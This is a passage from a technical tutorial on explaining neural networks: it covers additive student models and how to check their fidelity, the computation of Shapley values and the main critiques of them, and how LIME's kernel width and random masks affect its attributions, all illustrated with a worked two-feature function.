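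The large network's student was slightly more accurate than the network, which may be because an additive student can't copy interactions. $F_1$ contains none, but a network mixes its features in every layer and can introduce some by accident. The earlier version of the paper gives the error between the large network and its student as 0.08, and $0.12^2 + 0.08^2$ is close to $0.14^2$, as we would expect if the student had dropped the accidental interactions and kept the rest of the network's error. As an explanation, the student therefore makes the network look slightly more accurate than it is.

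Tan and colleagues also used the curves to predict where the networks' errors would be larger or smaller. The large network's error was 0.17 at points where its curves departed from the true ones, against 0.14 overall. The small network's error was 0.42 at points where its curves matched the true ones, against 0.48 overall. Both differences are modest, but they are in the predicted direction, which was not guaranteed.

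A second experiment used the records of real pneumonia patients. Doctors often convert a measurement into ranges, such as mild, moderate and high fever. The researchers trained a network on records in which experts had converted measurements this way, and then fitted students whose inputs were the original measurements. The students had no direct information about the ranges, but their curves for blood oxygen and respiration rate changed at the expected boundaries. Curves made of trees always have steps, so these students should be compared with students of a second network trained on the unconverted measurements. Tan and colleagues judged the match from plots and give no score for it.

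High fidelity to a network doesn't make a student a good model of the data. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear students that closely approximated a network but predicted worse than the network, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The $F_1$ experiment has the same pattern, with errors of 0.12 and 0.02. For learning about the data, an additive model trained directly on it is a better choice than a student.

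### Checking fidelity

Fidelity should be measured on inputs that the student didn't train on and reported in units that mean something to the reader. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models on data from a large stroke trial to predict either death or a combined outcome of death or dependency within six months. They approximated each of 32 models with a surrogate (another word for a student) of 42 terms, nearly all for single features. The average $R^2$ on later patients was 0.959 overall and 0.925 for neural networks. Even at 0.925, the surrogates' log-odds differed from the networks' by an average of 0.30, enough to change a patient's odds by about 35%.

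The same experiment shows that a surrogate's good average fit can hide serious flaws in a model. Liu and Yang planted flaws in copies of their models. One kind of flaw lowered the log-odds by 1 for patients who met two or three conditions, such as an age of at least 75 and a systolic blood pressure of at least 180. This cut the predicted odds by almost two thirds for 6% to 13% of the patients. Yet for the logistic regression models, including the flawed copies, the surrogate's $R^2$ never fell below 0.968.

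Finding such problems requires looking at the *residuals*, the differences between the network's outputs and the student's. For the worked function, the residual is $x_1(x_2^2 - 1/3)$. Its average is flat at zero when plotted against $x_1$ alone or $x_2$ alone. The pattern appears only on a grid of both features, where the residual near either end of $x_2$'s range is positive for $x_1$ near 1 and negative for $x_1$ near −1. Residual plots for single features can therefore look perfect even when the student misses an interaction completely.

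Liu and Yang tested particular subgroups by adding an indicator for the subgroup to a main-effects fit and reading its coefficient. They had first planned to use the average residual in the subgroup, but it understated the planted shifts, probably because the main effects absorb part of a shift, removing it from the residuals. A script that searched for subgroups this way, and for the two other kinds of flaw in similar ways, found all 24 planted flaws. Its writers knew what kinds of flaw to look for, so it would probably do worse on a network whose flaws nobody had planted.

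Breaking the error down by region also helps. Overall error is an average weighted by how many test inputs fall in each region, so a region with few inputs can have a large error without changing the average much. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted logistic students around single inputs and measured the mean squared difference in predicted probability. It was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the input being explained. The same applies to global students. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate can smooth away distinct regimes, and recommends marking the regions where it is unreliable.

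Repeating the fit on different samples shows which curves the data determine. If a curve moves a lot while the fidelity stays the same, readers shouldn't rely on its details. The cause is usually a pair of correlated features, such as the two temperatures in Bikeshare. Fitting both SAT and SAS is another easy check, because a pattern that comes from the network should appear in both. According to *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), surrogates of different types can be equally accurate while relying on completely different features. A stable curve can still be a poor explanation. For the worked function on $[-1, 1]$, every refit will give nearly the same flat curve for $x_2$.

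None of these checks covers inputs outside the training range. The student of the worked function trained on $[0, 1]$ has an error of at most $1/3$ in that range, and spline and tree versions of it agree closely there. At $(-1, 1)$, however, both are badly wrong. The network outputs −2, but a spline student that extends its curve for $x_1$ as a straight line gives −1, and a tree student, whose curves stay level beyond the last split, gives about $1/3$.

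Synthetic inputs could widen the range, but many of them may be impossible. When Burger added Gaussian noise to census records, about 73% of the resulting records broke a physical constraint, for example by having negative capital gains, and preserving the correlations between features didn't help. It seems better to draw each curve only where there is data, and to mark the amount of data along the axis.

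### Whether the same outputs mean the same reasons

If a student matched the network on every possible input, any attribution that depends only on inputs and outputs would be the same for both. Real students match only approximately, and the match is known only for the inputs tested. Even a very close match can produce different attributions. For example, adding $0.01\sin(100x_1)$ to a network changes its output by at most 0.01, but changes its gradient by up to 1. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) argues more generally that matching a teacher on one measure doesn't imply matching it on others, and criticizes distillation papers for rarely reporting what a student has lost.

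In most of the experiments, the student is itself a neural network. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, distilled ResNet-152, a large image classifier, into the smaller ResNet-34. The students trained on a mixture of the true labels and the teacher's probabilities. A weight $\alpha$ set how much the teacher counted, and a temperature $T$ set how far its probabilities were spread over the less likely classes. The researchers used two gradient methods to see which parts of an image a student relied on: Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap, and Guided Grad-CAM, which produces a fine one. They then measured how much of the heat fell inside hand-drawn outlines of the object.

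| Student | Accuracy | Coarse heat on the object | Fine heat on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 73.3% | 9.2% | 20.3% |
| $T = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 74.0% | 9.7% | 18.5% |
| $T = 4$, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 74.0% | 9.5% | 18.6% |
| $T = 4$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 73.3% | 8.2% | 18.1% |
| $T = 10$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 73.4% | 8.4% | 18.5% |
| $T = 4$, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 71.6% | 7.7% | 16.1% |

Czufarow and Babin conclude that distillation transfers the broad regions highlighted in a network's heatmaps more readily than the fine detail, and that giving the teacher too much weight damages both. The result for coarse heatmaps is shaky because two experiments in the paper disagree. In the first, the undistilled ResNet-34 has a coarse score of 9.2%, and distillation at $\alpha = 0.5$ and $T = 4$ appears to lower the score by a tenth. In the second, which uses various pairs of networks, the undistilled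 ResNet-34 scores 6.3% at the same accuracy as before. The student distilled from ResNet-152 scores 8.3%, so distillation appears to raise the score by a third. Fine detail is lost in both experiments.

Measuring how much heat falls on the object also has a flaw, because it tests whether a student relies on the regions people would use, and the teacher may rely on others. In the second experiment, a small vision transformer's fine score fell from 6.9% to 3.2% after distillation from a large one, which counts as a serious loss. But the large transformer's own score was 3.2%, and the distilled student also matched it almost exactly on the other three heatmap measures. With ResNet-152 as the teacher, distillation moved the student's fine score away from the teacher's 33.9%, from 22.8% down to 18.5%. Comparing averages like these is only a rough substitute for comparing the heatmaps image by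 image.

In *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) directly compared students' attributions with their teacher's, for networks that classify wading birds. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes attributions backwards through a network. One student trained only on the teacher's outputs, while a second also had to match the teacher's intermediate layers. The second student's heatmaps resembled the teacher's more closely, and the gap between the students widened when there was less training data. In some images, only the second student still relied on the bird's head and beak. The second student was also more accurate (93.6% against 90.8%), so part of the difference may be that it copied the outputs better. *Explainable Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Medical Image Classification*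 (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion, but it only compares heatmaps of X-rays and tissue samples by eye.

Other studies have compared the networks' internal features and found that distillation does bring student and teacher closer. Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, grouped internal features from many networks by how similarly they behaved. Distilled students shared 170 groups with their teachers, compared with 96 for networks of the same size trained without distillation. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, found that students' internal features resembled the teacher's more when the students trained on its outputs rather than on labels, especially with little data.

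The most relevant numbers for attribution come from Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*. They masked words in a prompt and computed an effect for every set of words. For two words $a$ and $b$ it is

$$I_{ab} = v(ab) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\emptyset),$$

where $v$ is the model's score for the correct answer with only those words visible. They then took the tenth of the sets with the largest effects in the teacher and in the student, and counted the overlap. It was 20–22% before distillation and 21–32% after it, across three fairly old families of language models and six distillation methods. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by 10% on average. Distillation therefore helped, but even in the best case two thirds of the teacher's strongest effects were not among the student's strongest.

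These percentages don't carry over to additive students, because a network student can reach the right output through interactions of its own, which an additive student lacks. An additive student's curves also show its complete reasoning, whereas a heatmap of a network student includes the heatmap method's errors. For both kinds of student, though, matching the teacher's outputs doesn't fully determine the reasons behind them, so the reasons have to be compared directly.

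An additive student is fairly easy to check by changing one feature in many real inputs, running the network again, and comparing each change in the output with the change in that feature's curve. In the FICO check, the network's prediction rose along with the curve for 70% of applicants. The curve is a poor guide for the other 30%, and an additive student cannot show which applicants these are. The individual changes matter more than their average because opposite changes can cancel, as they do for $x_2$ in the worked function on $[-1, 1]$.

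### What people could do with the curves

An explanation also has to be readable. Tan and colleagues showed 50 people one explanation each of the Bikeshare network and asked them six questions. The participants were doctoral students in technical subjects or people who had taken a course in machine learning. There were six explanations, all distilled from the network: additive curves for five features, additive curves for two features, a decision tree with four levels, a decision tree with two levels, a linear model with two features, and a list of five rules. The numbers of people in the table are inferred from the published percentages, which imply groups of 12, 7 and 6.

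| Task | Curves, 5 features | Tree, 4 levels | Curves, 2 features | Tree, 2 levels | Linear, 2 features | Five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the top two features in order | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Described the daily peaks in demand | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Computed the effect of a change in temperature | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
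| Found an error in the data | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | – | – | – | 0 of 6 |
| Average time in minutes | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 14.9 |

The curves showed the general pattern best. Three quarters of the people with five curves noticed that demand peaks in the morning and again in the late afternoon, and nobody with a tree did. Most of those with the larger tree described a single rise and fall over the day. Everyone with the linear model said that demand increases with the hour, which matches the model's straight line but not the network.

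The two-level tree did clearly better than the two curves on one task, which asked how the prediction changes at 11 o'clock when the temperature rises from 15 to 20. All seven people with the tree answered correctly, compared with only one of the seven with the curves. A likely reason is that a small tree prints the predicted numbers in its leaves, while someone reading a curve has to estimate two heights and subtract them. The advantage disappeared with the four-level tree. The two-level tree was also less accurate than the two curves, with an error of 1.30 against 1.14, so its readers got exact answers from a worse approximation.

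With groups this small, only the large differences are informative. Nine of 12 against none of 12 and seven of seven against one of seven are both hard to attribute to chance, but the differences in naming the top two features and in finding the data error could easily be chance. The study also measured how well people read an explanation, not whether they formed true beliefs about the network. The correct order of the features, for instance, came from the student models. Shown the curves for the worked function on $[-1, 1]$, a careful reader would have ranked $x_2$ as irrelevant, and that answer would have counted as correct.

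## Computing Shapley values

The additive student left 2/3 of the prediction at (1, 1) unexplained because it could not represent the interaction. Shapley values account for the full prediction. Computing them starts with every feature absent and adds the features one at a time. Each feature's credit is the change in output when it is added. This credit depends on the order in which the features are added, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

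With $d$ features there are $d!$ orders, but many of them put the same set $S$ ahead of feature $i$. The members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ ways and the features after $i$ in $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways, which gives the usual formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v$ is the value function.

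With a baseline of (0, 0), the worked function outputs 0 with no features, 1 with $x_1$ only, 0 with $x_2$ only and 2 with both. With marginal masking, the corresponding outputs are 0, 4/3, 0 and 2. The two features can be added in only two orders. Each cell gives the credit of $x_1$, then that of $x_2$.

| Order | Baseline (0, 0) | Marginal masking |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 1, 1 | 4/3, 2/3 |
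| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Average | 3/2, 1/2 | 5/3, 1/3 |

When $x_2$ arrives first it earns nothing, because it has no effect without $x_1$. When it arrives second it collects the whole interaction.

### The axioms and what they settle

*Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) lists the four axioms from which the formula follows. Game theorists call completeness *efficiency*. *Symmetry* requires two features to get equal shares if they would add the same amount to every set containing neither. It concerns $v$ rather than the network's wiring, so the two features in the moving-company example could get unequal shares.

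The *dummy* axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes $v$. With a single baseline or marginal masking, this covers every input that the network ignores. Under *linearity*, adding or rescaling value functions adds or rescales their attributions in the same way. For example, if an ensemble averages the logits of ten networks, its logit attributions are the averages of theirs, but this doesn't hold for the ensemble's probabilities.

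The four axioms determine the attributions only for a given $v$, so the user still has to choose the output, the list of features and the masking.

Linearity is the axiom that critics most often question. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) quote a game theory textbook's description of it as "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and the dummy axiom. Without linearity, a method could give dummies nothing and divide the total equally among the other features. For the worked function, this gives (1, 1) under either kind of masking. But Kumar and colleagues concede that this rule is useless even for a linear model, because a feature with a huge coefficient would get the same share as one with a tiny one. Some axiom like linearity therefore seems necessary.

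Published versions of the formula can contain errors. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a three-feature example in which Lundberg and Lee's definition produces values that add up to 1 instead of 2. The formula above doesn't have this error.

### An equal share of every interaction

The averages in the table follow a general rule. Suppose that the features are independent and the masking is marginal. Rearranging the definition of the functional ANOVA then gives

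$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} f_T(x_T),$$

so a piece $f_T$ is part of the output exactly when all the features in $T$ are present. In any order, the piece enters when the last of its features arrives, and that feature gets all the credit for it. Each feature in $T$ is last equally often, so each receives $1/|T|$ of the piece on average:

$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk}(x_i, x_j, x_k) + \dots$$

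*Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) states the same result. For the worked function at (1, 1), the main effects are 4/3 and 0, and the interaction is 2/3. The Shapley values are therefore 4/3 + 1/3 = 5/3 and 0 + 1/3 = 1/3, as in the table.

The argument also works for a single baseline, but the main effects and interactions are different. With the baseline (0, 0), the main effects at (1, 1) are 1 and 0 and the interaction is 1, matching the terms of the formula $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$. In the family of splits with main effect $(1+c)x_1$, the Shapley values at (1, 1) are $(3+c)/2$ and $(1-c)/2$, with $c = 0$ for the baseline (0, 0) and $c = 1/3$ for marginal masking. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) proves more generally that each value function of this kind corresponds to exactly one decomposition of the model. Hiabu and colleagues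 worked out the decomposition for marginal masking with dependent features. Every interaction is still shared equally, but the components no longer match those of the functional ANOVA.

A feature's Shapley value includes part of every interaction the feature takes part in, so it also depends on the other features' values. With marginal masking, the Shapley value of $x_2$ is $x_1(x_2^2 - 1/3)/2$, which is 1/3 at (1, 1) and −1/3 at (−1, 1). The additive student's curve gives 0 at both points. When the Shapley values of $x_2$ are plotted against $x_2$ for many inputs, the points spread vertically instead of forming a curve, which is a useful sign of an interaction.

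### Estimating the values by sampling orders

The formula requires $v$ for all $2^d$ sets of features. That means 16.8 million sets per prediction for the 24 features of the FICO data, and about $10^{236}$ for the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit. Calculating Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021, *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*), so there is probably no fast exact method that works for every game.

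The simplest approximation is to average over a random sample of orders:

1. Shuffle the features and compute $v$ with all of them absent.
2. Switch them on in the shuffled order, computing $v$ after each one, and credit the change to the feature that has just arrived.
3. Repeat with $m$ independent shuffles and average each feature's credits.

One shuffle takes $d + 1$ evaluations of $v$ and gives a credit for every feature. With marginal masking, each value of $v$ is an average over background records, so 100 records would mean $100(d+1)$ runs of the network per shuffle. Drawing one record at random for each shuffle and using it as the baseline reduces this to $d + 1$ runs. The estimate is still correct on average, because a marginal Shapley value is an average of single-baseline ones.

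The estimate is unbiased. Its standard error is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the feature's credits across shuffles, so halving the error takes four times as many shuffles. For the worked function with marginal masking, the credit for $x_1$ is either 4/3 or 2, so $\sigma_1 = 1/3$ and 100 shuffles give a standard error of about 0.03. The sampled credits can be used to estimate $\sigma_i$ without further model evaluations, so it makes sense to report the resulting confidence interval. Merrick and Taly criticized existing methods for omitting it.

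The number of shuffles needed grows slowly with the number of features. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), which uses Shapley values to price training data, derives a bound that also applies here. If the output is a probability, about 5,500 shuffles are enough to bring all 24 attributions within 0.05 of their true values with 95% confidence. For 784 features, the number is about 8,300. But each shuffle also requires 31 times as many values of $v$, so the total rises from about 140,000 to 6.5 million.

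A common improvement is to follow each shuffle with its reverse. If two features interact, one comes later in the shuffle and the other comes later in the reverse, so the average splits their interaction equally. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a single shuffle and its reverse give the exact Shapley values when no interaction involves more than two features. When interactions involve more features, the pairing usually helps, but *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) shows that it reduces the variance only if a feature's credits in the two directions are negatively correlated. Mitchell and colleagues choose all the orders together so that they are well spread out, and get smaller errors than existing methods for the same number of model runs.

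Completeness cannot be used to check any of these estimates, because the credits from a single shuffle already satisfy it. In one example from Mayer and Wüthrich, two features interact only with each other and three others have a more complicated interaction. One shuffle and its reverse gave the exact Shapley values for the first two. For the other three, the estimates were −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34, while the true values were −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78, although both sets add up to 0.27. Better checks are to compare estimates from separate batches of shuffles or to test the code on a problem small enough to solve exactly. The climate study did the latter with 14 factors and all 16,384 combinations.

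### Why trees are easier than networks

A decision tree gives the same output for every input that reaches a given leaf, and the path to the leaf usually tests only a few features. Take a single baseline and one leaf. Some features on the path must be present for the masked input to reach the leaf, because only the actual value passes the test. Others must be absent, because only the baseline value passes. All other features are irrelevant to that leaf. If $r$ features must be present, $a$ must be absent and the leaf's output is $c$, the leaf contributes

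$$c\,\frac{(r-1)!\,a!}{(r+a)!} \quad\text{and}\quad -c\,\frac{r!\,(a-1)!}{(r+a)!}$$

to the Shapley value of each feature in the first and second group respectively. For instance, a leaf with output 6 that needs two features present and one absent contributes 1, 1 and −2. By linearity, one can add up the contributions of all the leaves, then of all the trees in an ensemble, and average over baselines. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, use the same leaf-by-leaf form to compute interactions as well, in time proportional to the number of nodes for each interaction.

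A typical neural network doesn't break down into small cases, because every hidden unit can combine all the inputs and the output can contain an interaction for every set of features. Exact computation is still practical for a network with 10 or 15 inputs, which is small enough for the full formula. It is also practical for a neural additive model, whose Shapley values with marginal masking are its curves, shifted to average zero. For other networks, one has to sample feature orders or fit an approximating model to the network's outputs on masked inputs, as KernelSHAP does.

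### Inputs that could not occur

Kumar and colleagues also object to inputs spliced from different records. If a dataset's third feature is the product of the other two, for instance, drawing its value from another record almost always breaks that relationship. Averaging over feature orders makes this worse. Every position in the order is equally likely, so half of a feature's credit comes from inputs in which about half or more of the other features are missing.

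Conditional masking avoids these inputs, but Kumar and colleagues show that it makes the attributions depend on which redundant features are included. Suppose we add an exact copy of $x_2$ to the worked function's dataset and leave the function and the rest of the data unchanged. The conditional Shapley values at (1, 1) change from 5/3 for $x_1$ and 1/3 for $x_2$ to 16/9 for $x_1$ and 1/9 each for $x_2$ and its copy, so the combined share of $x_2$ falls from 1/3 to 2/9.

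One proposed remedy, asymmetric Shapley values, averages only over orders that put causes before their effects. If $x_2$ causes its copy, the copy gets zero. With equal weight on every permitted order, $x_2$ still gets only 2/9, so the remaining shares don't return to what they were without the copy, contrary to what Kumar and colleagues say. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) instead divides each conditional value into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between features. The model's part is zero for any feature the model doesn't use.

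When the analyst knows which features are linked, such as a product and its two factors, a simpler approach is to treat them as one player, including or excluding them together.

### Interactions hidden in one number

Another objection applies even when the features are independent. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies $d$ independent features, each with an average of zero. The average output is zero unless every feature is present, so each feature gets exactly $1/d$ of the prediction, even if one has a far larger value than the rest.

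A feature's main effect and interactions can also cancel in its Shapley value. Hiabu and colleagues give the example $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, with standardised features that have a correlation of 0.3. At (1, −0.7), the main effect of $x_1$ is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its Shapley value is zero. With independent features, the same cancellation happens at (1, −1). *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that, with three or more features, one can alter a value function so that a different order of adding features raises the output fastest, without changing any Shapley value.

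The usual reply is to report the interactions separately. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced SHAP interaction values, based on an older measure called the Shapley interaction index. For a pair of features, one computes how much the effect of $i$ changes when $j$ is present:

$$\nabla_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

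Averaging this over sets $S$ that contain neither feature, and giving half to each, yields

$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{2\,(d-1)!}\,\nabla_{ij}(S), \qquad \phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i}\phi_{ij}.$$

In this method, the remainder $\phi_{ii}$ is called the main effect. For the worked function with marginal masking, $\nabla_{12} = 2 - 4/3 - 0 + 0 = 2/3$. Each feature gets half of this, 1/3, and the remainders are 4/3 and 0, which are the true main effects.

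The remainder is a pure main effect only if no interaction involves more than two features. A three-way interaction enters it with a weight of −1/6, because the pairwise terms subtract more than the feature's share of that interaction. Versions of the index for larger sets can recover the whole decomposition, but the number of terms soon becomes unmanageable and the sampling error can grow quickly. Thies and colleagues found that a correction that improved their estimates for single features often worsened those for larger interactions. Readers can probably use no more than the few largest pairwise terms.

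Interaction values also don't prevent the related mistake of reading a Shapley value as advice on how to change a feature. Kumar and colleagues give the one-feature model $2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$ the output is 2, which is its maximum, and the average output is 0, so the feature's Shapley value is +2. Raising $x$ further would lower the output, though someone who wanted a higher output might take the positive value as a reason to raise $x$.

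### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva made a more radical objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a set of features *sufficient* if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. They found functions for which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one has a value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

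*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example in which the only relevant feature has a Shapley value of 0. Two binary features are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs −1/2 if $x_2 = 0$ and 3/2 if $x_2 = 1$. At (1, 1), fixing $x_1$ guarantees the output, so only $x_1$ is relevant. The subset values are 3/4 for no features, 1 for $x_1$, 5/4 for $x_2$ and 1 for both, so the Shapley values are 0 for $x_1$ and 1/4 for $x_2$.

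The arithmetic is right, but the zero comes partly from the same cancellation as before, since the main effect of $x_1$ is 1/4 and its half of the interaction is −1/4. The zero is also an average over baselines. The attribution of $x_1$ is 1/2 from the baseline (0, 0), −1/2 from (0, 1), and 0 from the two baselines with $x_1 = 1$. An analyst who looked at the interaction or at individual baselines would see that $x_1$ matters.

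The credit for $x_2$ is harder to dismiss, though it measures something different from relevance. Shapley values explain why the output is 1 rather than the average of 3/4, and learning that $x_2 = 1$ does raise the expected output. Relevance concerns what guarantees an output of 1, so Shapley values with ordinary masking are unsuitable for finding such a guarantee. Kumar and colleagues add that people may not find the average a natural comparison, and here no input produces 3/4.

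In 2023, *Explainability is NOT a Game* called the whole idea of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that some sets of features should never count. The same critics now keep the Shapley formula and say the problem is the value function. They replace it with one that sets $v(S) = 1$ if $S$ is sufficient and 0 otherwise, which in the example gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

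For numerical outputs, this version needs a tolerance for how far the output may move and still count as the same. In the worked function at (1, 1), fixing $x_1$ keeps the output between 1 and 2. With a tolerance below 1, neither feature is sufficient alone and the values are (1/2, 1/2). With a tolerance of 1, they become (1, 0). The values always add up to 1, so they no longer measure how much of the output each feature accounts for. The guarantee must also hold for every possible input, so the values again depend on implausible ones.

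Checking sufficiency is also hard for a large network, so the critics' software, nuSHAP, checks it only on a sample of inputs. If that sample is the training data and the features are continuous, exact matches are again rare, so nearly every feature looks sufficient by itself.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the five highest-ranked features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. They report "essentially no correlation", which is too strong. The average score was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, though that dataset has only four features, and zero for handwritten digits. The experiment shows that the two definitions often disagree in practice, but not which ranking is better, because it has no independent measure of importance.

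## Fitting students to masked versions of one input

Each output computed while sampling orders helps to estimate the credit of only two features, the one just added and the one added next. An analyst can get more out of the same network runs by using them as training data. The analyst masks many different subsets of one input's features, records the network's output for each, and fits a student that predicts the output from the mask. This is distillation with masks as the student's inputs, where $z_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is present and $z_i = 0$ if it is absent. The teacher's outputs are the values of $v$, so the choice of baseline matters as much as before.

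For the worked function at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the four masks give outputs of 0 with neither input present, 1 with only $x_1$, 0 with only $x_2$, and 2 with both. A linear student $b + w_1z_1 + w_2z_2$ can't fit all four exactly, because $x_2$ adds 1 when $x_1$ is present and nothing when $x_1$ is absent. Its coefficients therefore depend on how much weight each mask gets.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a linear student with the most weight on masks close to the full input. For an image, the procedure is:

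1. Divide the image into regions of similar pixels and treat each region as a feature.
2. Draw random masks in which each region is present with probability 1/2, and fill the absent regions from a baseline image.
3. Run the network on each masked image.
4. Fit a weighted linear model to the masks and outputs, and read the attributions from its coefficients.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, write the last step, apart from the constant $b$, as minimising

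$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\pi(z)\,\big(v(z) - b - w \cdot z\big)^2\right] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-k/\sigma^2},$$

where $k$ is the number of absent features. The function $\pi$ is the *kernel*, and its width $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls as more features go missing. The second term is a penalty that keeps the coefficients small.

Weighting the masks this way is equivalent to including each feature independently with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$. Without the penalty, each coefficient is the average effect of adding its feature to a random set drawn this way. In the worked function, adding $x_1$ has an effect of 1 without $x_2$ and 2 with it, so $w_1 = (1-p) + 2p = 1 + p$. The same calculation gives $w_2 = p$.

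| Kernel width | $p$ | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide (equal weights) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| $\sigma = 1$ | 0.73 | 1.73 | 0.73 | 2.46 |
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.98 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 2.96 |
| Very narrow | close to 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

As the kernel narrows, the answer approaches (2, 1), the effects of removing each feature alone from the full input. These effects sum to 3, although the output is 2, because removing either feature eliminates the whole interaction.

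The kernel width can change the sign of an attribution, as *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows for LIME on tabular data. The same happens in the worked function when we explain the input (1/2, 1) from the baseline (−1, 0). Adding $x_2$ lowers the output by 1 when $x_1$ is absent and raises it by 1/2 when $x_1$ is present. The attribution of $x_2$ is therefore −1/4 with equal weights and +1/2 with a very narrow kernel, and it crosses zero at a width of about 1.2. Both values are correct averages over different sets of masks, so an analyst who reports a LIME attribution should also report the width.

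### Instability and its repairs

LIME can also give different explanations for the same image and settings, because the masks are random. Tan, Tian and Li ran it twice on one image with 16,384 masks each, and the overlap between the two explanations was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They trace this to the default width of 0.25 for images. At that width, a mask with one region missing gets a weight of about $10^{-7}$. If the image has 20 regions, a mask with half of them missing gets about $10^{-70}$. Only about two random masks in 100,000 leave out fewer than two of the 20 regions, so a sample of 16,384 will probably contain none. The fit then depends on the few masks closest to the full image.

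With weights this small, the penalty also dominates the fit and pushes every coefficient towards zero. In the worked function with a width of 0.25 and $\lambda = 0.001$, the coefficients are about 0.00006 and 0.00003 instead of nearly 2 and 1. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, saw the same effect on a wine dataset, where narrowing the kernel to 0.1 should have made the explanations more local but made all the attributions zero.

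One fix is to draw the masks from the weighted distribution, so that the network isn't run on masks that barely affect the fit. Tan, Tian and Li prove that this converges to the same answer as LIME with far fewer samples. It doesn't help at the default width of 0.25, though, because each region would be absent from only one draw in about nine million. Nearly every draw would be the unmasked image, and two runs of the method could agree simply because neither had learned anything. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends large widths instead. This works, but a large enough width gives all masks practically the same weight, so the kernel has almost no effect.

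Masking is a crude way to explore the neighbourhood of an input. Tan, Tian and Li treated images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, as vectors of pixel values and found that the distance between LIME's masked images and the original was typically about 70% of the original's length. They propose adding small random noise to the features instead, which needs no reference image. As the noise shrinks, the student's coefficients approach the gradient.

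LIME has a further problem on tabular data because it usually divides each feature's range into bins, and the student's inputs show only whether each sampled value falls in the same bin as the original. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) shows that such a student generally has some error near the input, even when the model being explained is linear. More samples make the coefficients more stable but can't remove this error.

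### The weights that give Shapley values

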